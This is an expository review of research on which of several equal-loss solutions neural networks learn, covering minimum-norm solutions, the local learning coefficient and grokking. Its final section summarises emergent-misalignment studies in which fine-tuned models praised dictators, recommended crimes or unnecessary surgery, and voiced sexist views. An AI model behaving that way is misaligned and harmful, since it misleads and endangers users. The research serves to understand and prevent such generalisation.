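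- General linear solutions include every setting of the weights with that error.
- Least-squares solutions have the smallest overall map W₂W₁.
- Minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest combined size of hidden activity and output weights.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest weights.

Here size means the sum of squares. A network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output illustrates the families. Its output is c(ax₁ + bx₂), and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. Every solution has ac = 1, but b can take any value because x₂ is zero in training. The last column gives the average squared error from small random noise in the weights, divided by the noise's variance.

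| Family | Example (a, b, c) | Hidden activity at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | (10, 3, 0.1) | 10 | 0.3 | 100.01 |
| Least-squares | (10, 0, 0.1) | 10 | 0 | 100.01 |
| Minimum representation norm | (1, 3, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum weight norm | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In larger networks, general and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden representation. For example, on a task that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a minimum-error solution in which the items' hidden activities, plotted as points, outline an elephant. In the two minimum-norm families, the training data determine how similar the hidden activity is for every pair of items, so only rotations and reflections of the whole pattern remain free.

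Least-squares solutions resist input noise as well as any solution can, but their representations can still be almost arbitrary. In networks that resist weight noise, the task determines the representations. Braun and colleagues found that the same principles held in simulations of nonlinear networks.

This may explain why Picbreeder's networks are orderly. Every generation changed some weights at random, and people continued only from pictures they still liked. Lineages whose pictures survived such changes would have had an advantage. In the linear theory, this resistance to weight changes is the property that constrains representations. Training networks to reproduce the skull image with noise added to their weights would test this.

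### Variation among recurrent networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) measured how much solutions vary across recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their hidden activity from each step to the next. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two values across a delay, generating sine waves and tracking a position from movements. They stopped training each network shortly after it reached a fixed error threshold for its task.

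For groups of 50 networks that differed only in seed, they compared behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training, patterns of activity over time, and weights, after allowing for reordered neurons. Four factors affected how similar the networks were:

| Change | Behaviour on longer sequences | Activity over time | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More similar | More similar | Less similar |
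| Stronger feature learning | Less similar | More similar | Less similar |
| Wider network | More similar | More similar | More similar |
| Penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More similar | More similar | More similar |

Feature learning means reshaping the hidden representation during training instead of relying on the initial random features. Huang and Rajan suggest that strong feature learning fits a network too closely to its training task, so small differences matter more on unfamiliar sequences. Whatever the cause, networks with more similar internal activity can behave less alike outside the training distribution.

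The benefit of width somewhat supports the hope that larger models find better representations. But the study measured agreement between networks, and wide networks could all share the same fractured solution.

### What similarity scores can show

Researchers often compare two networks by measuring how similar the hidden activity within each network is for every pair of inputs, then correlating the two sets of measurements. Another method tests how well a linear formula can predict one network's activity from the other's.

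Both methods can mislead if the networks have flexible representations. When Braun and colleagues compared least-squares networks that computed different functions, the correlation was statistically significant at some times and not at others as the weights changed from one equally good solution to another. Linear prediction also failed between some networks that computed the same function. A least-squares network's activity predicted a minimum weight-norm network's activity well, but the reverse prediction was poor, so a low score does not prove that two networks compute different functions.

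Similarity can also come apart from generalization. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of two-layer linear networks on separate samples from the same noisy source. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. For large networks, they derived the correlation between the two hidden representations:

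ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

The table compares this correlation with the error on new inputs, excluding unavoidable noise, that a standard formula for linear regression predicts. The noise variance is 1 throughout.

| α | S | Error on new inputs | Correlation between representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
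| 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.36 |

A stronger signal makes the representations more similar, whether there is plenty of data or too little. The error stays the same with plenty of data but increases with too little, because each network then misses part of a larger signal.

Similarity is still related to error, however. At α = 1, where the networks have just enough freedom to fit their training examples exactly, the correlation falls to zero and error is highest. Umar and Laio also found a dip in similarity in ReLU networks and in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Random errors in the classifiers' training labels also made their representations less similar.

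Umar and Laio also compared a linear and a ReLU network trained on the same data, measuring how well closeness in one network's representation predicts closeness in the other's. The linear network usually had the lower error, but the ReLU network's representation predicted the linear network's better than the reverse. They conclude that task performance is a poor guide to the quality of a representation. But in this task the right answer depends on only one direction in the input, so a network can discard information about every other direction without making its answers worse.

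## Equal-loss algorithms and the local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory proposes that when several solutions have the same loss, which one training reaches depends on how much of the weight space near each one has almost the same loss. The local learning coefficient measures this. The theory's theorems show that Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, favours solutions with lower coefficients. Nobody has proved that gradient descent does the same, but researchers have used the coefficient to influence which of two rules a network learns.

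### Volume near a minimum

Choose a solution, let the loss rise above its value there by at most ε, and measure the volume of the nearby weight settings that qualify. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly like

ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the data pin down all d weights of a network, the qualifying region has a width proportional to √ε in every direction, and λ is d/2. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing to λ, and a direction in which the loss rises only like w⁴ contributes 1/4.

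Halving ε divides the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best by 2^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) therefore describes λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify weights that halve the gap to the best loss. Many settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, so its λ can be far below half the number of weights.

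The earlier two-weight network, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², has λ = 1/2 at every solution, although its curvature varies. The loss is at most ε when w₁w₂ is within √(2ε) of 1, so the weights that meet this limit form a strip along the curve of solutions. For ε = 0.0001, the strip is about 0.02 wide at (1, 1) and 0.003 wide at (10, 0.1). Dividing ε by four halves the width at both points, and the strip's area near any solution shrinks in proportion to √ε.

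Smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, so the rescaling objection to curvature does not apply to λ. For the same reason, λ is the same at (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), even though noise of a fixed size does more damage at (10, 0.1). The solutions of the network with duplicate features also all have λ = 1/2, even though they give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

Curvature alone doesn't always determine λ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of the loss a²b². At a = b = 0 every second derivative is zero, as if neither weight affected the loss, but λ is still 1/2. The region where the loss is below ε is a cross along the two axes, and its area shrinks like √ε × log(1/ε). A second number, the multiplicity, accounts for such logarithms.

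### Free energy and the choice between solutions

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. It multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that the network with those weights gives to the training data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. With n examples and an average cross-entropy loss L, the multiplier is e^(−nL), so settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n lose almost all their probability. The volume of the remaining settings is roughly proportional to n^(−λ).

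The posterior probability of the region around a solution is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lower free energy gets more of the probability. The full theorem also includes a smaller term for the multiplicity and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 30, a complex one has λ = 50, and there are a million samples. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the complex solution's penalty is larger by 20 × 13.8 = 276. The complex solution is more probable only if its loss is lower by more than 276/1,000,000, or about 0.00028 per sample. If the losses are equal, the formula gives odds of about 10¹²⁰ to 1 for the simple solution.

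With only 1,000 samples, the complex solution would need a loss lower by 0.138 to be preferred. If its loss is lower by 0.001, it becomes preferred at about 250,000 samples. More data makes small differences in loss more important, so the preference for a low λ decides the outcome only when losses are extremely close.

Watanabe also proved that the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data is approximately λ/n above the minimum. In the example, this excess is 0.00003 nats for the simple solution and 0.00005 for the complex one. The result assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Levine points out that the theory does not guarantee that the solution with the lowest coefficient behaves as intended rather than relying on a shortcut that fails on other distributions.

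### Estimating the coefficient

Measuring the volume directly is impossible in a large network. The standard estimator, by Edmund Lau and colleagues, samples weights near a solution and measures how much the loss rises:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss on a small batch, pull the weights slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
3. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, recording the loss.
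4. Compute

estimate = nβ × (average recorded loss − loss at w*)

The setting nβ controls how strongly sampling is weighted towards low loss, and γ controls the pull towards w*. If γ is small, movement along a direction that the data determine raises the loss by an average of 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, which is the direction's contribution to λ.

With realistic settings, the estimate depends on curvature even when λ does not. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the result for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature μ contributes

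½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

The table applies this formula to the two-weight network. Wang and Murfet used the settings in the top row for networks that classify strings of brackets.

| nβ | γ | Estimate at (1, 1) | Estimate at (10, 0.1) | True λ at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found a much wider spread in a real network. When they kept its weights fixed and changed only γ and the sampler's step size, their estimates of the local learning coefficient varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that two estimates can be meaningfully compared only if both use the same settings. Their estimates are also hard to compare with exact theoretical values.

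Some bad estimates are easy to spot. An estimate close to zero may mean the steps were too small for the sampler to move. A negative estimate means the sampler found points with lower loss than w*, so w* was not a minimum. For example, suppose the loss is ½(u − 0.1)² and training stops at u = 0. With nβ = 100 and γ = 500, the estimate is −0.07, although the loss is quadratic and has λ = 1/2. Researchers who track the coefficient during training risk getting negative estimates, because most intermediate networks are not at a minimum.

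Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, studies an alternative that does not need the loss at w*. It multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)², which also gives 1/2 for each direction that the data determine. Measuring each loss on a small batch adds noise, which inflates the variance. Cai measured this noise by evaluating the same weights on several fresh batches, then subtracted it. At one stage of training small networks on handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance.

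In all five networks, the uncorrected variance fell between passes 40 and 100 through the data, while the corrected variance dipped mid-training and then rose. However, the corrected variance may not equal the local learning coefficient either, because away from a minimum, a slope with no curvature also makes the sampled losses vary.

### Two rules for strings of brackets

In *Patterning* (January 2026), Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule a network learns by changing the local learning coefficients of the competing solutions. They used a task from Li and colleagues in which small transformers decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. For example, "(())" is correct and "))((" is not, although both have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

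The training data contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Two rules therefore fit every training example. The counting rule checks only that the numbers are equal, while the nesting rule also checks that every closing bracket has an earlier partner. Testing a network on held-out strings from the same source cannot show which rule it uses. On the excluded strings, a network that uses the nesting rule is right nearly every time, and one that uses the counting rule is wrong nearly every time.

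*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports that LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, consistently learned a hierarchical rule on a similar task. Transformers learned different rules depending on the seed and training settings.

Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that affect the two solutions differently. They sampled weights near those of each of 30 trained networks and measured how the loss on each of 1,024 strings covaried with the total loss. This covariance gives the string's susceptibility, which estimates how much a network's local learning coefficient would change if the string counted slightly more in training. They then compared the three networks most accurate on the excluded strings with the three least accurate.

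Two recognisable kinds of string stood out:

- **Almost nested** strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". The method predicted that adding them would raise the coefficient of nesting solutions.
- **Almost equal** strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in "))(())". The method predicted that adding them would raise the coefficient of counting solutions.

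Both rules reject almost nested and almost equal strings, so adding these strings to the training data gives no direct evidence for either rule. Wang and Murfet made one training set with 36,600 almost nested strings and another with about 76,000 almost equal strings, removing some of the original incorrect strings from each. They measured the local learning coefficients of existing networks on the new data, then trained 100 new networks on each set.

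| Training data | Coefficient of nesting networks | Coefficient of counting networks | Mean accuracy of new networks on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Much higher | Almost unchanged | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | Much lower | Slightly lower | 0.497 |

When the training data included more almost nested strings, all 100 new networks learned the counting rule. Adding more almost equal strings instead led more networks than before to learn the nesting rule. Both results went in the predicted direction. They are stronger evidence than a correlation among finished networks because the researchers designed the data before training the new networks.

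The explanation for the second result was wrong, however. The almost equal strings were supposed to make counting solutions more complex, but they mainly made nesting solutions simpler. The difference between the coefficients still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their estimates hold only for very small changes in the data, and the experiment replaced a large part of the training set.

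The strings could also have influenced training for reasons unrelated to the coefficient. In an almost equal string, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by only two, so the string is hard to reject by counting. But for much of the string, the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening ones, so a network that detects this error can reject the string easily. Extra examples may teach the network to detect the error. A control experiment could add strings that strengthen the same cue but leave the difference in coefficients unchanged.

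Matching networks on accuracy also does not isolate the effect of the local learning coefficient, λ. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of 10 in λ has the same effect on free energy as a loss difference of 10 × ln(200,000)/200,000, or about 0.0006 nats. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so two networks that classify every string correctly can easily differ by that much.

Wang and Murfet also applied the method to a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit predicts "cat". When they gave no weight in training to the tokens most closely tied to such repetitions, the circuit barely formed. When they doubled or quadrupled the weight of those tokens, it formed earlier. These networks did not have equal losses, since the ones without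 the circuit predicted ordinary text worse. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

### Data that fit two group operations

Another experiment tested whether the coefficient predicts which of two complete rules a network learns. It used groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as addition modulo 59. Researchers chose two groups with 120 elements each, one of which was the set of all ways to reorder five objects. They matched the elements of the two groups so that the operations agreed on 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs. They then trained small networks only on those 7,920 pairs, so the data supported both operations equally.

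Of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, about 90 memorised the training pairs and learned neither operation, four learned the reordering operation on all inputs, and six learned the other one. Of 10,000 networks trained on a smaller version of the task with 24 elements, 93 per cent learned neither operation, 6.5 per cent learned the one for reordering four objects, and 0.5 per cent learned the other.

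The estimated coefficients partly fit the theory. Networks that had learned the more common operation tended to have lower coefficients than those that had learned the rarer one, and both groups tended to have lower coefficients than networks that had learned neither. But many networks that had learned neither also had low coefficients. They may have learned some other simple rule that fits the training pairs.

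The coefficient was also highly correlated with the final training loss, which the researchers had not expected. Within a single training run, the coefficient often rises as the loss falls, because the network lowers its loss by becoming more complex. Across the trained networks, however, those with the lowest losses had the lowest coefficients. Both terms of the free energy therefore favoured networks that learned the common operation, so the experiment cannot show which term mattered. Separating their effects would require comparing networks with the same loss.

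### Grokking as a change of solution

In grokking, a network gets almost all its training examples right early on but fails on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them rises abruptly. The memorising and generalising solutions both have a training loss near zero, so grokking looks like a move between two solutions with nearly equal loss.

Cullen and colleagues tested this idea in March 2026 on addition modulo 53. They trained 100 networks with different seeds, each with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs, and estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. On average, the coefficient rose while the networks were memorising, then fell while accuracy on new examples rose sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The coefficient also fell sharply in the group experiment whenever a network learned either operation.

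This pattern is consistent with training moving from a complex solution to a simpler one of similar loss, but it doesn't show that the lower coefficient caused the move. The free-energy theorem describes what happens as the number of examples grows, while grokking happens as training continues on the same examples. Cullen and colleagues accept this distinction, using the coefficient to identify which solution Bayesian inference would prefer and attributing the timing of the change to training dynamics.

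Their exact formulas do not predict the fall either. For a network with K neurons that adds modulo p, the formula for the late, generalising solution is

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

With K = 1,024 and p = 53, the formula gives 80,896. The network has 162,816 weights, so the coefficient can be at most half that, 81,408, and the formula therefore describes a solution with almost no free directions. The upper limit derived for the memorising solution is ½pK, or 27,136, so by these formulas the coefficient would rise rather than fall as the network moved away from memorising.

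The two formulas are not directly comparable, because the one for memorising holds the first layer fixed and counts only the second layer's weights. Cullen and colleagues describe the later value as a generic reference and note that a solution with fewer distinct neurons would have a lower coefficient. In their measurements, the final estimate rose in proportion to both K and p, as the formula predicts. They take this as a sign that a wide network's solution is not just a narrow network's solution with unused neurons added.

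Whether a low coefficient favours an understandable algorithm is a separate question. Levine lists as an open problem whether the exact solutions of modular addition with the lowest coefficient must give each contributing neuron a single frequency, as in the circular algorithms described earlier. He starts with addition modulo 5 in a network with nine hidden neurons.

### What the coefficient adds to curvature

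Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian. It rose and fell with the local learning coefficient until the end of grokking, but then began to rise again while the coefficient continued to fall. They conclude that curvature is not a complete measure of complexity.

The trace is only one summary of curvature, though. It sums the curvatures in all directions, while the coefficient roughly counts the directions that the data constrain. Suppose a network has four directions with curvature 1 each, and further training changes these curvatures to 8, 0, 0 and 0. The trace rises from 4 to 8, but the coefficient falls from 2 to 1/2. A full list of the curvatures would show both changes, so a divergence between the two does not prove that the coefficient contains anything beyond curvature.

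Ji and colleagues tested this directly in November 2026 on the version of Pythia with about a billion weights. They divided it into 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 ordinary layers) and examined 154 copies saved during training. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in a nested string. Without using any measure of geometry, they switched off components and altered their outputs to identify 26 that carry out this computation.

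Under standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained solution. Pulling the weights back more strongly did not solve the problem, because the estimate then mostly reflected the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore changed one component at a time and kept only samples that nearly preserved the model's predictions. For each sample, they compared the actual rise in loss with the rise expected from curvature alone.

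When the random changes to the weights were about 2.5 per cent of a weight's typical size, the average loss matched the curvature estimate to within 0.04 per cent in the median case. At one of the larger settings of nβ, the typical correction for effects beyond curvature was 0.032 per cent of the coefficient estimate. Near these trained weights, the coefficient estimate added almost no information beyond the curvatures.

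Counting directions still gave different information from adding up curvatures. Between neighbouring copies of the model, changes in the trace of the Fisher information, which sums the curvatures, had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much switching off the component altered the predictions. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The count of directions was more specific to individual components, but its correlation with these effects was only 0.09 among the 26 components of the bracket computation. Once formed, these components became more important by acting more strongly in directions that already mattered, which does not change the count.

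Samples that moved farther from the trained weights did capture information beyond curvature, but this was mainly a trend across the whole model and did not identify the components that mattered. The estimate also never converged. Over the highest settings tested, increasing the sampler's penalty on loss a hundredfold raised the estimate about sixteenfold, because smaller and smaller curvatures began to contribute.

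These results weaken the case for using the coefficient to locate computations in large models. They have less bearing on its use in *Patterning*, because Ji and colleagues studied the components of one model on one artificial task and did not compare complete solutions with equal loss. The rank correlation between the coefficient and the effect of switching off components was also much weaker on natural text with brackets (0.16) than on the artificial strings (0.64).

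### Bayesian posteriors and gradient descent

The main objection to these explanations is that developers train networks by gradient descent, while the theorems describe Bayesian posteriors. A posterior is a distribution over all possible weights and does not depend on a starting point. Gradient descent follows a single path from its initial weights and may never come near the solution with the lowest free energy.

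Gradient descent and the posterior can differ greatly, as they do in the network with duplicate features. The initial weights alone determine which solution gradient descent reaches, while the posterior would spread its probability along the whole line of solutions according to the prior. In the two-weight network, by contrast, the noise in stochastic gradient descent slowly moves the weights from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), although λ is the same at both points. The posterior also gives somewhat more probability to the region around (1, 1), because the strip is about seven times as wide there, but this advantage does not grow with the amount of data.

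Some theory connects gradient descent to Bayesian learning. Under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent with small, noisy steps behaves like sampling from a version of the posterior, with the learning rate and batch size setting the amount of noise. Levine also cites Khan and Rue, who derive stochastic gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations of one Bayesian rule. But gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and a real training run may stop long before its weights settle into the predicted distribution. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis and regard their retraining results as further evidence for it.

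The same results also show where the correspondence fails. With 200,000 training strings and equal loss, a difference of 1 in λ would favor the simpler solution by about 200,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors. Yet of the networks trained on the original strings, most learned the counting rule and some learned the nesting rule. Posterior samples would split this way only if the two solutions had almost equal free energies. It seems more likely that a lower coefficient makes a solution easier for training to reach, but the outcome of many individual runs still depends on the seed.

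Levine proposes studying this problem first in deep linear networks, where mathematicians can describe training exactly. Such a network learns the components of its task one after another, so its loss stays nearly constant for long periods and drops with each new component. During each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The volume of nearby weights with equal or lower loss does not shrink to zero there, so the usual coefficient is undefined. Researchers would have to find a replacement, then prove or refute that it rises each time the loss falls.

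## Narrow and general misalignment learned from the same data

A language model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn a narrow rule, to answer medical questions badly, or a general rule, to be harmful on every subject. Both rules fit the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning usually makes the model harmful on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what a model's developers intend. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to follow each rule. The general rule reached a lower loss on the training data, so choosing the model with the lower loss would here mean choosing the more dangerous one.

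### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning models on code with security flaws could make them broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their main result, that a model trained on 6,000 such examples praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The effect therefore depends on the apparent intent behind the code as well as its flaws.

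The effect is measured by having a second language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In Nadaf's version of the test, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

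Models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers, which made them hard to study. Soligo and colleagues used GPT-4o to write new training data. For a topic such as medicine, it wrote harmless questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Other data sets covered risky financial advice and extreme sports. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, models trained on the new data gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent, and general misalignment appeared even in models with 0.5 billion weights. Some of these models recommended unnecessary surgery for profit or said that women should support male leaders.

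In a preregistered survey conducted before the effect became public, experts failed to predict the result of such fine-tuning.

### Two rules with zero loss

A model with two weights shows how both rules can fit. Let its harmfulness be a + bm, where m is 0.3 for a medical question and −0.3 for any other. The weight a makes the model harmful on every subject, while b makes the harm depend on the subject. Fine-tuning uses only medical questions and aims for a harmfulness of 1, so the loss is ½(a + 0.3b − 1)². All three solutions in the table have zero loss:

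| Solution | a | b | Harm, medical | Harm, other subjects | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1 | 0 | 1.74 |
| General rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.92 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Gradient descent finds the smallest solution, which is close to the general rule because the medical feature is weak and the narrow rule would need a large b. If m were 1 and −1, gradient descent would reach a = b = 0.5, which is the narrow rule. The result therefore depends on how easily the model can use the subject of a question to turn harmful behaviour on and off. Language models recognise medical questions easily, but a small change to their weights may not be enough to make harmfulness depend on that recognition.

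### A penalty that produces the narrow rule

Soligo and colleagues first tried to teach the narrow rule by mixing bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, but this did not work. Models became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With a smaller share of bad examples, they learned neither the narrow rule nor the general one well.

They then penalised changes in behaviour outside medicine. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one on another subject, such as finance. During fine-tuning, the model minimised

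cross-entropy on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

The setting β determines how much the penalty counts. The team applied the method to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights:

| Fine-tuning data | Bad answers, medical questions | Misaligned answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | Under 5% | 0% |
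| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The model could therefore learn the narrow rule fully, but only when something in the loss asked for it.

If β was too low, a model could give no misaligned answers to the general questions but become broadly misaligned when the researchers multiplied its weight change by a larger factor. It had learned the general rule, but too weakly to give misaligned answers without the scaling. Models trained with a higher β did not become broadly misaligned when their weight changes were scaled up, and the researchers used only these models in their comparisons.

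Training repeatedly on very few examples also produced narrow models. With the smallest adapter, this worked with about four examples, but five sometimes produced general misalignment. The narrow models trained this way gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Efficiency

The researchers compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The steering vector is a fixed list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's activations in a middle layer. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row, and a rank-32 adapter adds the sum of 32 such products.

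To measure efficiency, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change. It still had the lower loss when each solution was scaled to its own best size, which was usually larger for the narrow one.

The losses were therefore not matched, unlike in most of the comparisons so far. A developer who picked the model with the lower loss on medical advice would get the one that is also harmful outside medicine. But part of the gap follows from the method, because adding a KL penalty can't lower the best loss that training can reach on the medical examples.

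When the team removed the penalty and continued training a narrow model on the medical advice alone, the model became generally misaligned, both with the steering vector and with LoRA. This is stronger evidence because it shows that ordinary training moves away from the narrow solution even when it starts there, and that no loss barrier stopped it.

It is less clear why the general solution should have a lower loss, since a perfect narrow rule would predict the medical advice just as well. One hypothesis from the team is that a narrow model sometimes fails to recognise that a question is medical, and such failures add heavily to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general model gives every token of the bad advice a probability of 0.50. The narrow model gives 0.52 to 99 per cent of these tokens, but for the rest it favours good advice and gives the bad-advice token only e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003.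 The average loss is then 0.69 nats for the general model and 0.73 for the narrow one, although the narrow model does better on nearly every token.

An objection to the hypothesis is that a model should rarely mistake a medical question for anything else, and could answer badly whenever it was unsure. Counting how often narrow models make large errors on single tokens would test it.

### Stability and influence on pretraining text

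The stability test adds noise to the finished weight change, as in the earlier experiments on overtrained models. If x is the change and y is noise at right angles to it, the noisy version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

At ε = 0.1, this keeps 99.5 per cent of the original change. Noise raised the training loss more for the narrow solution than for the general one at every noise level and for all three forms.

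This may partly repeat the finding on efficiency. If y has the same length as x, which keeps the overall size constant, a larger weight change receives more noise. In the two-weight example, the curvature is the same at every solution, so noise of a fixed size increases the loss equally for the narrow and general rules. But at ε = 0.1 in the formula above, the average squared error is about 25 times as large for the narrow rule, because its noise is larger and points more nearly in the direction that affects the loss. A test with noise of the same absolute size for both solutions would show whether the general one is also flatter.

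Soligo and colleagues also found that, for a weight change of a given size, the general solution altered the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. On medical questions, where the penalty had not applied, the general solution had about twice the KL divergence from the original model. They interpret the general solution as a concept already influential in the pretraining distribution. Fine-tuning can then easily strengthen this concept instead of building a new rule about medicine.

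The three measures describe a preference the researchers already knew about. In a talk on the work, Soligo conceded that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that the team has not used them to predict how models generalise and ran no pretraining experiments. A convincing test would be to apply the measures to another pair of rules before training, then see which rule the model learns.

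### Directions shared across data sets

If fine-tuning strengthens an existing concept, models trained on different subjects should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Directions from models trained on different data sets had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others.

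*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports the same pattern in the weights. Weight changes learned from different harmful data sets pointed in similar directions, and models interpolated between them stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. On its own, this linear mode connectivity is weak evidence for a single shared solution, because networks that rely on different features can also be connected without a loss barrier. Interpolating between a narrowly and a generally misaligned model would be more informative, because it would show whether the two rules lie in one low-loss region.

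Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the format of the data. The medical, financial and sports data sets all consist of people asking for advice, while the insecure-code data set asks the model to complete programs. Here are the average cosine similarities between misalignment directions in two models:

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
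|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent. These models therefore do not all share a single misalignment direction. The general solution may be several solutions that produce similar answers.

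### Twenty-nine training schedules

The narrow solution exists, and ordinary training might reach it with a different learning rate schedule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 schedules. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

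The researchers searched for pairs of runs in which one model had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on unrelated questions. A large difference in score would suggest a solution that had learned the financial advice without becoming so broadly misaligned. On questions designed to elicit harmful answers, they found these differences on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Number of questions | Largest such difference in alignment score | Correlation between training loss and alignment |
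|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The apparent exceptions nearly disappeared as the number of questions grew, so most of them came from sampling noise. Among these runs, training loss was a good indicator of behaviour on unfamiliar subjects. Models with lower loss on the financial advice were more harmful on other subjects.

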